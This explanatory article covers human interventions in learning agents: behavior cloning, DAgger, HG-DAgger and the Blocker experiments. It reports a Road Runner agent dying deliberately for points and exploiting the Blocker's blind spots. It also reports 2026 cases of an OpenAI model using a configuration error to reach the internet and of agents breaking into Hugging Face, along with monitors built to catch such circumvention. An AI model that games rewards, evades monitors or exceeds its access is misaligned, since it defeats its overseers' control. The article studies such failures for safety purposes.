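# Human intervention in learning agents: correcting errors and steering away from risky states

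## What is an intervention, and what can an agent learn from it?

A learning agent repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action, and changes its behavior as training goes on. An intervention is any act by which a human supervisor steps in while the agent is acting, such as blocking a move it was about to make, taking the controls for a few seconds, or ending the attempt. Interventions protect people and equipment from a partly trained agent. They also produce training data, because each one marks a moment when a person found the agent's behavior unacceptable and usually records what the person did instead. Research on how agents can use this data goes by several names, including interactive imitation learning and human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning. Most experiments use simulated cars, robot arms or video games.

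Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, distinguishes intervention from demonstration, where a person performs the task, and from evaluation, where a person only judges the agent's performance. An intervention has elements of both, because the person judges the agent's behavior by stepping in and often then gives a short demonstration.

Suppose a car is learning to drive on a road with a concrete barrier along the left side, and on this stretch it still steers slightly too far left. Each time step is a tenth of a second. The car starts to drift at step 0, its left wheels cross the lane line at step 20, and it hits the barrier at step 28 unless someone intervenes.

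### States, policies and rewards

The state is the part of the car's situation at one time step that affects what happens next, including its position, heading, speed and the traffic around it. The action is what the car does in that step. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) represents the state as 259 numbers and the action as two, one for steering and one for acceleration, in its experiments in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. Training changes the policy. A rollout is the sequence of states and actions produced by running a policy for a while on a road, in a simulator or in a forecast.

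Imitation learning trains the policy on a person's behavior. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, starts from a file of recorded states, each with the action the person took there, and adjusts the policy until it gives those actions high probability. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \pi(a_h \mid s)$ over the file, where $\pi(a_h \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the person's action $a_h$ in state $s$. Nobody has to define good driving, but the file contains only states that somebody drove through.

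In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward after each action, which is a number computed by a rule that someone chose beforehand. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually discounting rewards that come later. A value function estimates that total from a given state, or from a given action in that state. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −100, every other reward is zero, and each step of delay shrinks a reward by 5 percent. Under the drifting policy, the value is about −60 at step 18 and about −36 at step 8. An accurate estimate is therefore already clearly negative while the car is still well inside its lane, but accurate estimates are hard to get. An agent that learns only from reward has to hit some barriers to learn about them, and Goecks wrote in 2020 that such methods need thousands or millions of samples. Many intervention methods use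 no reward, and some of these build a substitute value function from the interventions.

Behavior cloning has a different weakness, called distribution shift, in which the states in the training data do not match the states the agent meets when it acts for itself. Competent drivers rarely end up half a meter from a barrier at an angle, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of that position. When a cloned policy makes a small error, it can arrive in a state with no similar example in its training data, and its errors can then compound. Cai and colleagues trained a policy by behavior cloning on 20,000 steps of human driving in MetaDrive. The human driver succeeded in 95 percent of test drives, while the cloned policy succeeded in none and covered 16 percent of the route on average.

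Interventions are appealing as data largely because they show what a person does in states that the agent's own driving led to, and ordinary demonstrations tend to lack such states.

### Blocking, taking over, stopping

The smallest intervention replaces a single action. At step 19 the policy proposes to keep steering left, the supervisor vetoes this and substitutes a harmless action, and the policy resumes control at step 20. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a version for video games in which a trained program, the Blocker, reproduces a human's vetoes. In Pong, the Blocker replaced a forbidden move with "Up". In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's action but removed "Fire". The supervisor also needs a rule for which actions to veto. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reserves vetoes for catastrophic actions, which are orders of magnitude worse than other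 mistakes, and allows the agent to take merely poor actions while it learns. Under this rule, the supervisor would block a turn into the barrier but allow a clumsy lane change.

In a takeover, a person controls the agent for a time and then hands control back. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, built a system for robot arms in which the operator holds a trigger, guides the arm with a hand controller, and releases the trigger when the policy seems ready to continue. The policy keeps running in the background during the takeover. Every ten control steps, it generates proposed actions for the next thirty steps, which the arm does not execute. The recording therefore contains both what the person did and what the policy would have done from the same physical state, whereas a plain demonstration contains only what the person did.

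The crudest intervention is to stop the whole run. In a simulator this does almost no harm, since the car goes back to the start. On a physical machine, how it stops matters, because stopping is not always safe. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and a car that halts in a fast lane may be hit. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, set out the three stop categories of a machinery standard, IEC 60204-1: cut the power at once, brake under control and then cut the power, or brake under control and leave the power on. An agent learns little from a stop, since it gets a judgment but no correction.

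### Who is driving

During supervised training two drivers share the car. Write $a_n$ for the action that the agent's policy proposes in state $s$, and let the intervention indicator $I(s, a_n)$ equal 1 if the supervisor steps in and 0 if not. The executed action is then

$$a = \begin{cases} a_n & \text{if } I(s,a_n)=0 \\ a_h & \text{if } I(s,a_n)=1 \end{cases}$$

where $a_h$ is the person's action. A policy usually gives probabilities, so Cai and colleagues state the same rule as a mixture, the behavior policy:

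$$\pi_b(a \mid s) = \pi_n(a \mid s)\,\bigl(1 - I(s,a)\bigr) + \pi_h(a \mid s)\,G(s)$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_h$ is the person's, and $G(s)$ is the total probability that the agent proposes an action the person will reject. Suppose that at step 18 the agent's policy continues the drift with probability 0.7 and straightens the wheel with probability 0.3. The person rejects only the drift and always responds to it by steering right. Then $G(s)$ is 0.7, and the car straightens 30 percent of the time, steers right 70 percent of the time and never drifts. An observer would see decent driving, but the person supplies 70 percent of the actions in this state.

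The formula implies that a clean safety record during training reflects the person and the agent together, so it doesn't directly measure how the agent would do alone. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that, if this is ignored, one intervention can be counted three times, as protection, as training data and as evidence of autonomy. If the car reaches its destination after a rescue, a naive learning rule may also reward the drift that made the rescue necessary. Gao and colleagues recommend marking the segments before, during and after each intervention in recordings, so that nobody attributes the person's corrections to the policy.

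Either the person or the machine decides when to set the indicator to 1. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) calls supervision human-gated when the person decides when to step in, and robot-gated when the machine decides and alerts the person. In human-gated driving, the supervisor sits beside the wheel and watches all the time, which is tiring and makes it impractical for one person to supervise many cars. A robot-gated supervisor can do something else until an alarm sounds. In both arrangements, the person provides the correction.

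In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a human gate can depend on the state, the agent's action and the action the person would have preferred, whereas a robot gate can use only the first two because the person has not yet demonstrated an action. Once the person takes control, the program can compare the two actions directly, and it returns control to the agent when the squared difference between them is small enough. Hoque and colleagues also require the estimated risk to fall below a threshold lower than the one that triggers a call, which leads to longer interventions and fewer switches.

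### Risky states

"Risky" needs a definition, since much of what follows depends on it. For a policy $\pi$, a state $s$ and a number of steps $H$, let

$$\rho_H^{\pi}(s) = \Pr\bigl(\text{serious failure within the next } H \text{ steps} \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi\bigr)$$

A state is risky when this probability exceeds some threshold, say one half, under the agent's current policy. We choose both $H$ and the threshold. At step 18, the car is still in its lane and ten steps from the barrier. If the policy never corrects the drift, the probability is 1 with $H = 10$ but 0 with $H = 5$, because the five-step window ends before the crash.

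If a better-trained policy drives the same car from the same position, speed and angle, it straightens the wheel within three steps, and its probability of a crash in the next ten is close to 0. Risk in this sense depends on both the state and the policy, so a list of dangerous places drawn up early in training goes out of date as the agent improves. In a MetaDrive example from the robot-gated paper by Cai and colleagues, an expert judges that a proficient agent can get around a curve without a collision and leaves it alone, while an alarm based on the variance of the agent's actions triggers a request for help. This is a single hand-picked moment, so it only illustrates the point.

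The definition also distinguishes risky states from hopeless ones. At step 27, a tenth of a second before impact with the concrete, a crash is unavoidable no matter who is steering. An intervention can prevent a failure only in states where the risk is high under the agent's policy and lower under the person's.

Other definitions of risk can disagree with this one. Hoque and colleagues define risk as 1 minus a learned estimate of the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. That measure has no fixed window, and Gao and colleagues point out that it concerns task success rather than physical harm. A car stopped permanently on the shoulder scores as very risky, though it may be in no danger of hitting anything.

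### When the person acts, and where the lesson applies

Discussions of "early" or "predictive" intervention often conflate two questions. The first is whether the person acts before or after the error. The second is which states the training rule applies the lesson from the intervention to. These can be the states in which the person was driving, the states that led up to the takeover, or predicted states that the car was about to enter but never did. Any answer to the first question can be combined with any answer to the second. In the table, the error occurs when the car crosses the lane line at step 20.

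| Lesson applied to | Person takes over at step 18, before the error | Person takes over at step 23, after the error |
|---|---|---|
| The present states | In the lane but drifting: straighten the wheel | Over the line: steer right, back into the lane |
| Earlier states | The steering in steps 8 to 17 was bad, although the car was still in its lane | The steering in steps 13 to 22 was bad, including the crossing of the line |
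| Predicted states | At the positions forecast for steps 19 to 22, most of them at or past the line, prefer the person's steering to the drift | At the positions forecast for steps 24 to 27, right up against the barrier, prefer the person's steering to the drift |

The columns differ in what the person demonstrates. A takeover at step 18 doesn't show how to return to the lane, because the car never left it. The rows differ in how much the training rule depends on assumptions. Using the present states requires little more than trusting the person. Attributing the problem to earlier states requires guessing where it began, and that guess is less reliable when the person stepped in before anything had visibly gone wrong. Using predicted states requires a forecast and the assumption that a correction meant for step 18 would still be right at step 22.

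Existing methods fall into different cells. According to the student survey *A Survey on Intervention-based Learning*, HG-DAgger, an early method built on human takeovers, trains only on the states in which the person was in control. Expert Intervention Learning also treats the agent's behavior just before a takeover as bad. Predictive Preference Learning, the method in the first of the two papers by Cai and colleagues, shows the person a forecast of the car's path and then applies the correction to the forecast states. The robot-arm system of Jiang and colleagues has the same timing, since it also shows the operator a forecast, but its coverage differs because each lesson stays tied to a state the arm physically reached.

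Jiang and colleagues call a correction proactive when the operator uses a preview of the robot's next movements to act before an expected error, and reactive when the operator has no preview and decides by watching what the robot is doing now. By this definition, a correction can be reactive even if it comes before the error, as when an alert passenger with no preview grabs the wheel at step 18.

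Readers of experiments need to keep the two questions apart. A trial that compares a method with a preview to one without may change both the timing of the corrections and the learning rule, so the result cannot be attributed to either one alone. Some designs avoid this problem. When Cai and colleagues replaced the human supervisor in MetaDrive with a trained network, they used the same takeover rule for every method. The network stepped in if the ten-step forecast contained a crash or a departure from the road, or if the car was too slow. Differences in the results therefore have to come mainly from what each method did with the corrections.

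## Why have a person watch an agent while it learns?

Watching an agent throughout its training takes a lot of a person's time, and for most of that time nothing goes wrong. The usual reason for doing it anyway is that there are some mistakes an agent must not make even once. *Trial without Error* made this argument in 2017 and tested it on three video games. The games and learning algorithms are now old, but few papers report as openly where their own scheme failed and what it would take to run it on harder tasks.

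### The argument

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, so they learn partly from their mistakes. A model-free agent, for example, learns directly which actions lead to reward, without building an internal model of what its actions will cause. At the start of training, its value estimate for steering into a barrier is arbitrary, and only experience changes that estimate. The agent therefore has to steer into a barrier, or do something similar, before it starts to avoid doing so. Similar actions count because neural networks generalize, so a car that has scraped one concrete wall may keep away from others.

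Some actions are unacceptable even the first time. *Trial without Error* calls an action catastrophic if the human overseer would not accept it under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Nobody has to formally define catastrophe under this approach, because any action the overseer refuses to allow counts as catastrophic.

If both claims hold, the agent's own learning cannot prevent the first catastrophe, so something outside the agent has to. A person could do this, but so could a few lines of code that cut the power when a robot arm leaves a marked area. The researchers turned to people because hand-written rules do not scale to complex settings, where accidents take many forms. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) adds that a person can foresee which situations are about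 to turn dangerous, while an agent early in training has seen too little to do so.

The argument applies only to agents that learn in the real world or in contact with real people, because a crash in a game or simulator does no harm. It also depends on the agent being model-free. An agent with a good model of the world could work out that an action is catastrophic without trying it, much as chemists avoid exposure to certain substances that have never harmed anyone. The researchers hope later work will make this possible, but the model would have to be right about exactly those situations the agent has never visited.

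To protect the agent, a person also needs time to react, which rules out tasks that are inherently fast. A programmer can slow down a computer task to suit the overseer, but the agent then gathers experience more slowly, and training may take too long to be practical.

### Simulation, penalties and imitation

An alternative is to let the agent make its catastrophic mistakes in a simulator and then move the trained policy to the real world. This can prevent many accidents, but preventing all of them requires a simulator that is accurate in the situations where accidents happen and a policy that works just as well in the real world. The researchers were most doubtful about simulating people. A pedestrian who sees a strangely hesitant car changes her behavior, and the car then has to respond. They considered it infeasible to simulate this interaction accurately for many tasks, and safety matters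 most in tasks that involve people. The objection is much weaker for a robot arm that sorts parts behind a fence.

Another option is to let the agent make the mistake and give it a very large penalty. This could bring the number of catastrophes close to zero, but not all the way, because the agent has to receive the penalty before it can learn from it. If the penalty exceeds everything the agent could gain in the rest of the attempt, a catastrophe is never worthwhile, and an ideal learner would stop after a few. For some machines, a few accidents at the start of training might be acceptable. The researchers measured how quickly the rate of catastrophes falls in practice.

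Imitation looks more promising, because an agent that starts from recordings of careful human driving begins far more safely than one that starts with random actions. Distribution shift can still carry it into states that the recordings do not cover. Goecks and colleagues point out that training from recordings usually takes place offline, so nobody can correct the agent when this happens. If reinforcement learning is then used to improve the policy, the agent starts exploring again and can learn catastrophic behavior that the demonstrations never contained. *Trial without Error* therefore recommends imitation as a starting point for training under human supervision but rejects it as a replacement for that supervision.

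These objections show that each alternative reduces the number of catastrophes without guaranteeing zero, but not that a person is always necessary. Human supervision therefore has to meet the same standard, and it is fair to ask whether it does.

### Four and a half hours of blocking

In the *Trial without Error* experiments, a human overseer vetoed the agent's catastrophic actions before they reached the game. Each veto also replaced the agent's reward with a penalty. The computer stored every state, the action the agent proposed, and whether the overseer blocked it. Two of the researchers acted as overseers and slowed the games down to keep up.

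After 4.5 hours they paused the game and trained the Blocker on these labels. The Blocker is a neural network that uses the screen image to score how likely the overseer would be to block a proposed action. It blocks every action that scores above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, so their procedure starts with a very low threshold and raises it only until the agent can learn the game. The Blocker then replaced the person, and the game ran at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

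Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers treated certain events as catastrophic. For comparison, they trained some agents with no supervision and others that had a human overseer at first but later received only the penalty, with nothing to block their actions.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | No supervision | Penalty only | Person, then Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | Far fewer, but they never stopped | None |
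| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | Far fewer, but they never stopped | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | More than 10,000, or 0.005 per frame | Far fewer, but they never stopped | 0.0001 per frame |

The agents in Pong and Space Invaders also learned to play well, so the Blocker did not prevent catastrophes by simply blocking everything the agents did. A run of at most a day can't establish that the catastrophe rate is exactly zero, but the difference from ten thousand catastrophes is large.

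The more surprising result is that the penalty failed to prevent all catastrophes. The agents learned to avoid most of them but kept causing some at a low, steady rate. In Pong and Road Runner, the researchers had set the penalty above the largest total reward available in a game, so a catastrophe could never be worth it. In Space Invaders, the penalty was a weaker deterrent because the learning algorithm cut every reward down to plus or minus one.

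In Pong, the researchers traced why the agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. The Blocker kept it out, but it still tried 0.012 times per game on average. Most of these attempts came from continued learning. A small part came from chance, because the policy picks actions at random according to their probabilities and will occasionally pick a bad one. When the researchers switched off learning but kept the random choice, the rate fell to 0.003. When they kept learning on but made the agent always take its most probable action, the rate rose to 0.079. With both learning and random choice switched off, it was zero.

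A neural network can lose something it has learned while it trains on other material, which is called catastrophic forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid a dangerous zone stops collecting experience of it, so later updates can erode the lesson until the agent tries the bad action again. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 0.3. If a penalty is the only safeguard, the agent relearns the lesson only by causing another catastrophe. The Blocker prevents that harm, but it has to stay in place even after the agent seems to have learned, because the agent may forget again.

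The Blocker for Pong also worked on agents it had not been trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with different network designs and a different learning algorithm, and by one agent that the researchers had deliberately trained to enter the forbidden zone. This saves labor, because a laboratory can pay for the human hours once and then use the same Blocker to test many agents.

### How the Blocker failed in Road Runner

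In Road Runner, the agent could gain points by dying. Players earn points on Level 1 by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote that chases them, and Level 2 takes a long time to master. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1 and collects those points again. Reinforcement learning agents were already known to find this trick, and the researchers wanted the Blocker to prevent it.

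The first version seemed to work early in training, when deaths were rare apart from a few brief spikes. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed until it nearly matched that of an unsupervised agent. Videos showed that the agent had started dying in a new way, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. That position looks unlike the rest of the game, and the Blocker presumably missed the danger because its training data contained nothing similar.

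The agent did not need to understand the Blocker to do this. It tried many actions at random, the Blocker stopped most of the fatal ones, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever got through and earned points. Training was in effect a long automatic search for the Blocker's mistakes. If the trial had ended after 15 million frames, it would have looked like a near success.

The researchers corrected wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, which took 20 minutes, and trained the Blocker again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. That is a fiftieth of the rate without supervision, but it still means a hundred deaths per million frames, and the aim was to have none.

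Much of the difference between the games probably comes from how easy the catastrophes are to recognize. In Pong, the catastrophe is a single visual pattern, with the paddle near the bottom, and the Blocker held up even against an agent trained to seek it out. Road Runner has many ways to lose a life. The person had also stopped overseeing the agent by the time it found the top corner, so nobody added the new case to the training data. The researchers suggest bringing the overseer back for further sessions as the agent's behavior shifts, which would help with this problem but take more of the person's time.

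### What it costs in human hours

*Trial without Error* gives a simple formula for that bill:

$$C = t \times k \times N$$

Here $C$ is the overseer's total time, $t$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs for training, and $k$ is the number of observations the overseer must look at for each catastrophic one. In Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $k$ was 166 and $N$ was 120. Their product is about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

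The figure is this small because a beginner at Pong attempts the catastrophe constantly. After about 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to avoid it, and $k$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, perhaps because it had trained in a similar game, the overseer would still have needed 120 examples to teach the Blocker to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen. Collecting them would have taken $0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120$ seconds, which is about 110 days around the clock, or more than 300 eight-hour working days.

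A safer agent makes the Blocker harder to train, because it supplies fewer of the examples that the Blocker needs. The paper's advice to begin with imitation adds to this problem, since the agent is then competent from the start.

A person also has to watch for longer when the dangerous states are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. The researchers estimated that the algorithms of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee them. At the Pong overseer's pace, this would take about two and a half years of round-the-clock work. They concluded that their version of the scheme would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to anything more varied.

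The formula also suggests ways to reduce the human time required. People cannot judge an observation in much less than a tenth of a second, which limits how far $t$ can fall. A Blocker that learns from fewer examples would lower $N$. Explaining why an action was catastrophic might help it do so, although the overseer would need time to give the explanations. An agent that deliberately looks for catastrophes early in training, while the overseer is there to block them, would lower $k$. Faster learning by the agent has opposing effects, because the agent reaches the dangerous parts of its world sooner but also stops attempting catastrophes sooner.

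The researchers also suggested calling the overseer only when the agent is near a dangerous or unfamiliar region. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person could take a break until the agent is about to enter a new room. Later researchers pursued this idea most actively, and it became the robot-gated supervision developed by Hoque and colleagues, among others. According to the 2017 paper, the program must either block every new kind of catastrophe itself or make sure that a person is watching when one could occur. Learned estimates of risk can't guarantee this. Where the task can wait, a program could instead hold back any suspicious action until a person has reviewed it.

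Goecks and colleagues reduced a different part of the human effort. They trained a simulated four-rotor drone to land on a small platform on top of a ground vehicle, and counted a landing as successful if it came within half a meter of the center. A person first flew the drone to provide demonstrations. The policy then flew while the person watched, holding down a trigger on the joystick to take over when the drone went wrong. The program added each correction to the training data and updated the policy during the session. Policies trained this way did better than policies trained on demonstrations alone for the same amount of human interaction, and they needed 32 percent less data on average to match them.

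Needing less data does not necessarily reduce $C$. A correction covers only part of a flight, so it produces less data than a full demonstration, but the supervisor still has to watch the whole flight. The study measured landings in a simulator and did not test whether an agent can learn without any catastrophes.

Companies that train large AI models have turned to automated monitoring, which replaces much of the human watching with computation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports on the monitoring that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, requires when its more capable models use tools during reinforcement learning. The system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. A company with enough hardware can provide that far more easily than years of human attention, and people step in only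 when an alert needs a decision. The Blocker also replaced human watching with computation, on a small scale, and Road Runner shows that an automated overseer can miss what it has not seen before.

### Catastrophes with distant causes

In all the experiments in *Trial without Error*, a change of course just before the catastrophe was enough to prevent it. The researchers call such catastrophes locally avoidable. In Pong, the agent can move its paddle up a moment before the paddle would enter the forbidden zone, and in Road Runner it can run away from the Coyote.

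In Pong, by contrast, the agent often can't avoid losing the point once the ball is about to pass the paddle, and the critical mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. Driving involves both kinds of error. If the car is drifting toward a barrier, the driver can correct it by turning the wheel in the last second or so. But a car that enters an icy bend much too fast may be impossible to save for several seconds before it leaves the road. The driver needed to brake earlier, on the dry straight, when nothing looked wrong.

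A locally avoidable catastrophe can still be prevented right before it happens, so the overseer only has to notice that it is about to happen. The overseers in these experiments needed no skill at the games. When the mistake that leads to a catastrophe happens much earlier, the overseer has to recognize it at the time, which requires a good understanding of the task and, in Pong, would require a good player.

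The Blocker also becomes harder to train, because it has to learn that an action is catastrophic from a screen that looks ordinary. Many actions that sometimes lead to disaster hundreds of frames later usually turn out fine, so a threshold strict enough to catch the rare fatal mistake would block a lot of normal play. Training would probably require more varied examples too, which raises $N$ in a formula that already gave discouraging results.

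The absence of catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders is therefore evidence about simple catastrophes that a last-moment action can prevent. The researchers claimed no more than this. They noted that driving involves both types of catastrophe and expected their scheme to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones.

In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for models that work on a task over long sessions. It examines the whole sequence of a model's actions, rather than judging each one separately, for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This suits violations that build up over many steps, each harmless by itself. It does not help with the icy bend, where the early mistake breaks no rule and the trouble appears only when it is too late.

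### Pausing a whole training run

The best-known interventions of 2026 were much coarser than blocking a move in a video game. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and paused the training of its most capable models. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff must now pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Such a pause halts every action in the run, including those nobody objected to, and gives the model no better action to learn from. OpenAI resumed training on October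 1, after it had blocked internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for remaining ways out. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, whereas the drifting car reaches its barrier in less than three. Anthropic, a competitor, has since postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no safety incident caused the delay.

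## How does a correction at the point of error teach the agent?

The simplest way to use a correction is to copy it, by applying behavior cloning to the steps where the person was in control. Unlike ordinary demonstrations, these recordings begin in states the agent reached through its own actions, which matters on long tasks.

### How small errors add up

A cloned policy copies the actions of an expert, which can be a person or a program. Suppose the policy chooses the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it stays in states the expert would also visit. A run lasts $T$ steps, and each step gets a penalty of 1 if something is wrong, such as a car being off the road, and 0 otherwise.

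Because of distribution shift, a low error rate in familiar states guarantees nothing after the first mistake. In the worst case the car never recovers, so a first mistake at step $t$ spoils all the $T-t+1$ steps that remain. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Adding up over all steps gives an expected extra cost of at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

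Ten seconds of driving is 100 steps. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the policy is right 99.9 percent of the time in familiar states, yet the formula allows about 5 bad steps per run. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the bound as $T^2\varepsilon$, which is 10. This bound is higher because it treats $\varepsilon$ as an average over the run, so the errors may cluster at the start. A policy that errs only in the first step, with probability 0.1, has the same average error rate, but in one run out of ten all 100 steps are bad.

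If each mistake affected only the step in which it happened, the expected cost would be $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1. The gap widens as tasks get longer. For 100 seconds of driving, $T\varepsilon$ is 1 and $T^2\varepsilon$ is 1,000, which is as bad as failing at every step.

These are worst cases, and on many roads a mistake does less harm. But Ross and colleagues also saw the problem in practice, in a racing game called Super Tux Kart. Their program learned to steer from a human player's laps on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. Training the program on more of these laps did not reduce its falls. The laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake.

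### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's actions in the states that the agent's own driving leads to. It works like this:

1. The expert drives, and the program trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives, and the program records every state it reaches.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those states.
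4. The program adds the newly labeled states to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the kart game, each round added one lap. The policy almost never fell off after five rounds, and after fifteen it never did.

The researchers also used DAgger on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a policy trained to copy it had no examples of what to do when Mario was pressed against one, and he often got stuck there. Under DAgger, Mario also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner then labeled those states and the policy learned to get out of them.

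The expert can also choose some of the actions in step 2, taking a smaller share each round. This stops a poor early policy from filling the dataset with near-identical states. In Mario it made little difference. On stages about 4,250 long, the agent travelled 3,030 on average when the expert's share halved each round, and 2,980 when the policy acted alone from the second round on.

DAgger also comes with a better bound. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and drives to the end. Now compare two runs. In one, the agent drives for $t$ steps and the expert drives the rest. In the other, the expert takes over one step sooner. The runs differ only in who chooses the action at step $t$. If the agent would have chosen the same action as the expert, the costs are equal, and otherwise they differ by at most $u$. Getting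 from a run driven entirely by the expert to one driven entirely by the agent takes $T$ of these swaps. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ now means the error rate in the states the agent reaches. A policy trained only on demonstrations may have a low error rate in the expert's states but a very high one in its own. DAgger trains on the agent's states, and Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds (roughly in proportion to $uT$), at least one of its policies meets this bound to within a constant. In the bound for DAgger, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, so it can still be large if no policy of the chosen kind can imitate the expert well in all of them.

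The proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which roughly means that it has one clear minimum. The linear controllers in the two games satisfy this assumption, but neural networks generally don't, so the bound can serve as a guide for today's robots but isn't guaranteed to hold.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

The bound now depends on $u$. Suppose the car steers left for one step in the middle of its lane, and an expert who takes over needs three steps to straighten it. If no error is worse than this, $u$ is 3 and the bound is $3 \times 100 \times 0.001$, or 0.3.

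Corrections help most where errors are recoverable. On a mountain road with no guardrail, one wrong turn of the wheel near the edge can send the car over, and no expert can bring it back. If that happens early in the run, the car loses nearly all 100 steps. Then $u$ approaches $T$, the bound rises back to 10, and DAgger guarantees no more than copying demonstrations did. The icy bend is similar because a takeover halfway through it comes too late to provide a useful correction.

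Since $u$ must hold for every state the agent might reach, a single unrecoverable state can make the bound very loose, even if the policy hardly ever errs there. The actual losses could be much smaller. DAgger's perfect laps after fifteen rounds come from a setting that suits it very well. The kart game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so no error could spoil the rest of a lap.

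### Giving the person the wheel

Labeling every state is hard on people. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out that a 30-second robot arm task at 20 actions per second has 600 states, and a person has to estimate the correct movement for each one.

Labeling while the agent drives isn't much better, because drivers rely on feeling the car respond and their steering has no effect. If control switches between person and agent from one step to the next, the steering feels delayed, and people may adapt by driving differently than usual. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), where "HG" stands for human-gated, dealt with this by changing who holds control.

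In HG-DAgger, the agent drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The person then takes over, steers back to a safe position, and has sole control until they hand it back. The program adds only the steps of the takeover to its training data. DAgger's bound does not apply to HG-DAgger because the proof assumes labels for all the states the agent reaches, and HG-DAgger has none for the states in which the person only watched.

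Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the agent had to weave between stationary cars about 30 meters apart. All the methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose performance became unstable in the later rounds. The researchers suspect that the human's labels had started to get worse because the steering felt delayed. HG-DAgger needed fewer labels in its last round because by then the agent was driving safely on its own.

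The researchers also tested the policies in a real car among simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had neither. The reported rates imply only about a kilometer of driving for each of the first two policies, and the researchers warn against reading much into the result.

The policy was a group of neural networks, and the program also recorded how much their outputs disagreed each time the person took over. It calculated a threshold from the last quarter of these readings. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per meter when it started from states where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started from states where it was below.

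Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't spot danger and react to it quickly.

### What to do with the agent's own steps

HG-DAgger discards the agent's own steps, which are most of what it records. Mandlekar and colleagues argued that a policy trained without these steps may behave quite differently from the one the person was watching, and so make new mistakes in new places. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps the agent's steps in the training data to hold the new policy close to the old one. Half of every training batch comes from steps the person controlled, and half from the rest. If the person controlled 1,000 steps and the agent 9,000, each of the person's steps counts nine times as much as one of the agent's.

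This is weighted behavior cloning, which minimizes the average of $-w(s,a)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $w(s,a)$ is the weight on each recorded step. HG-DAgger is the special case in which the agent's steps have zero weight.

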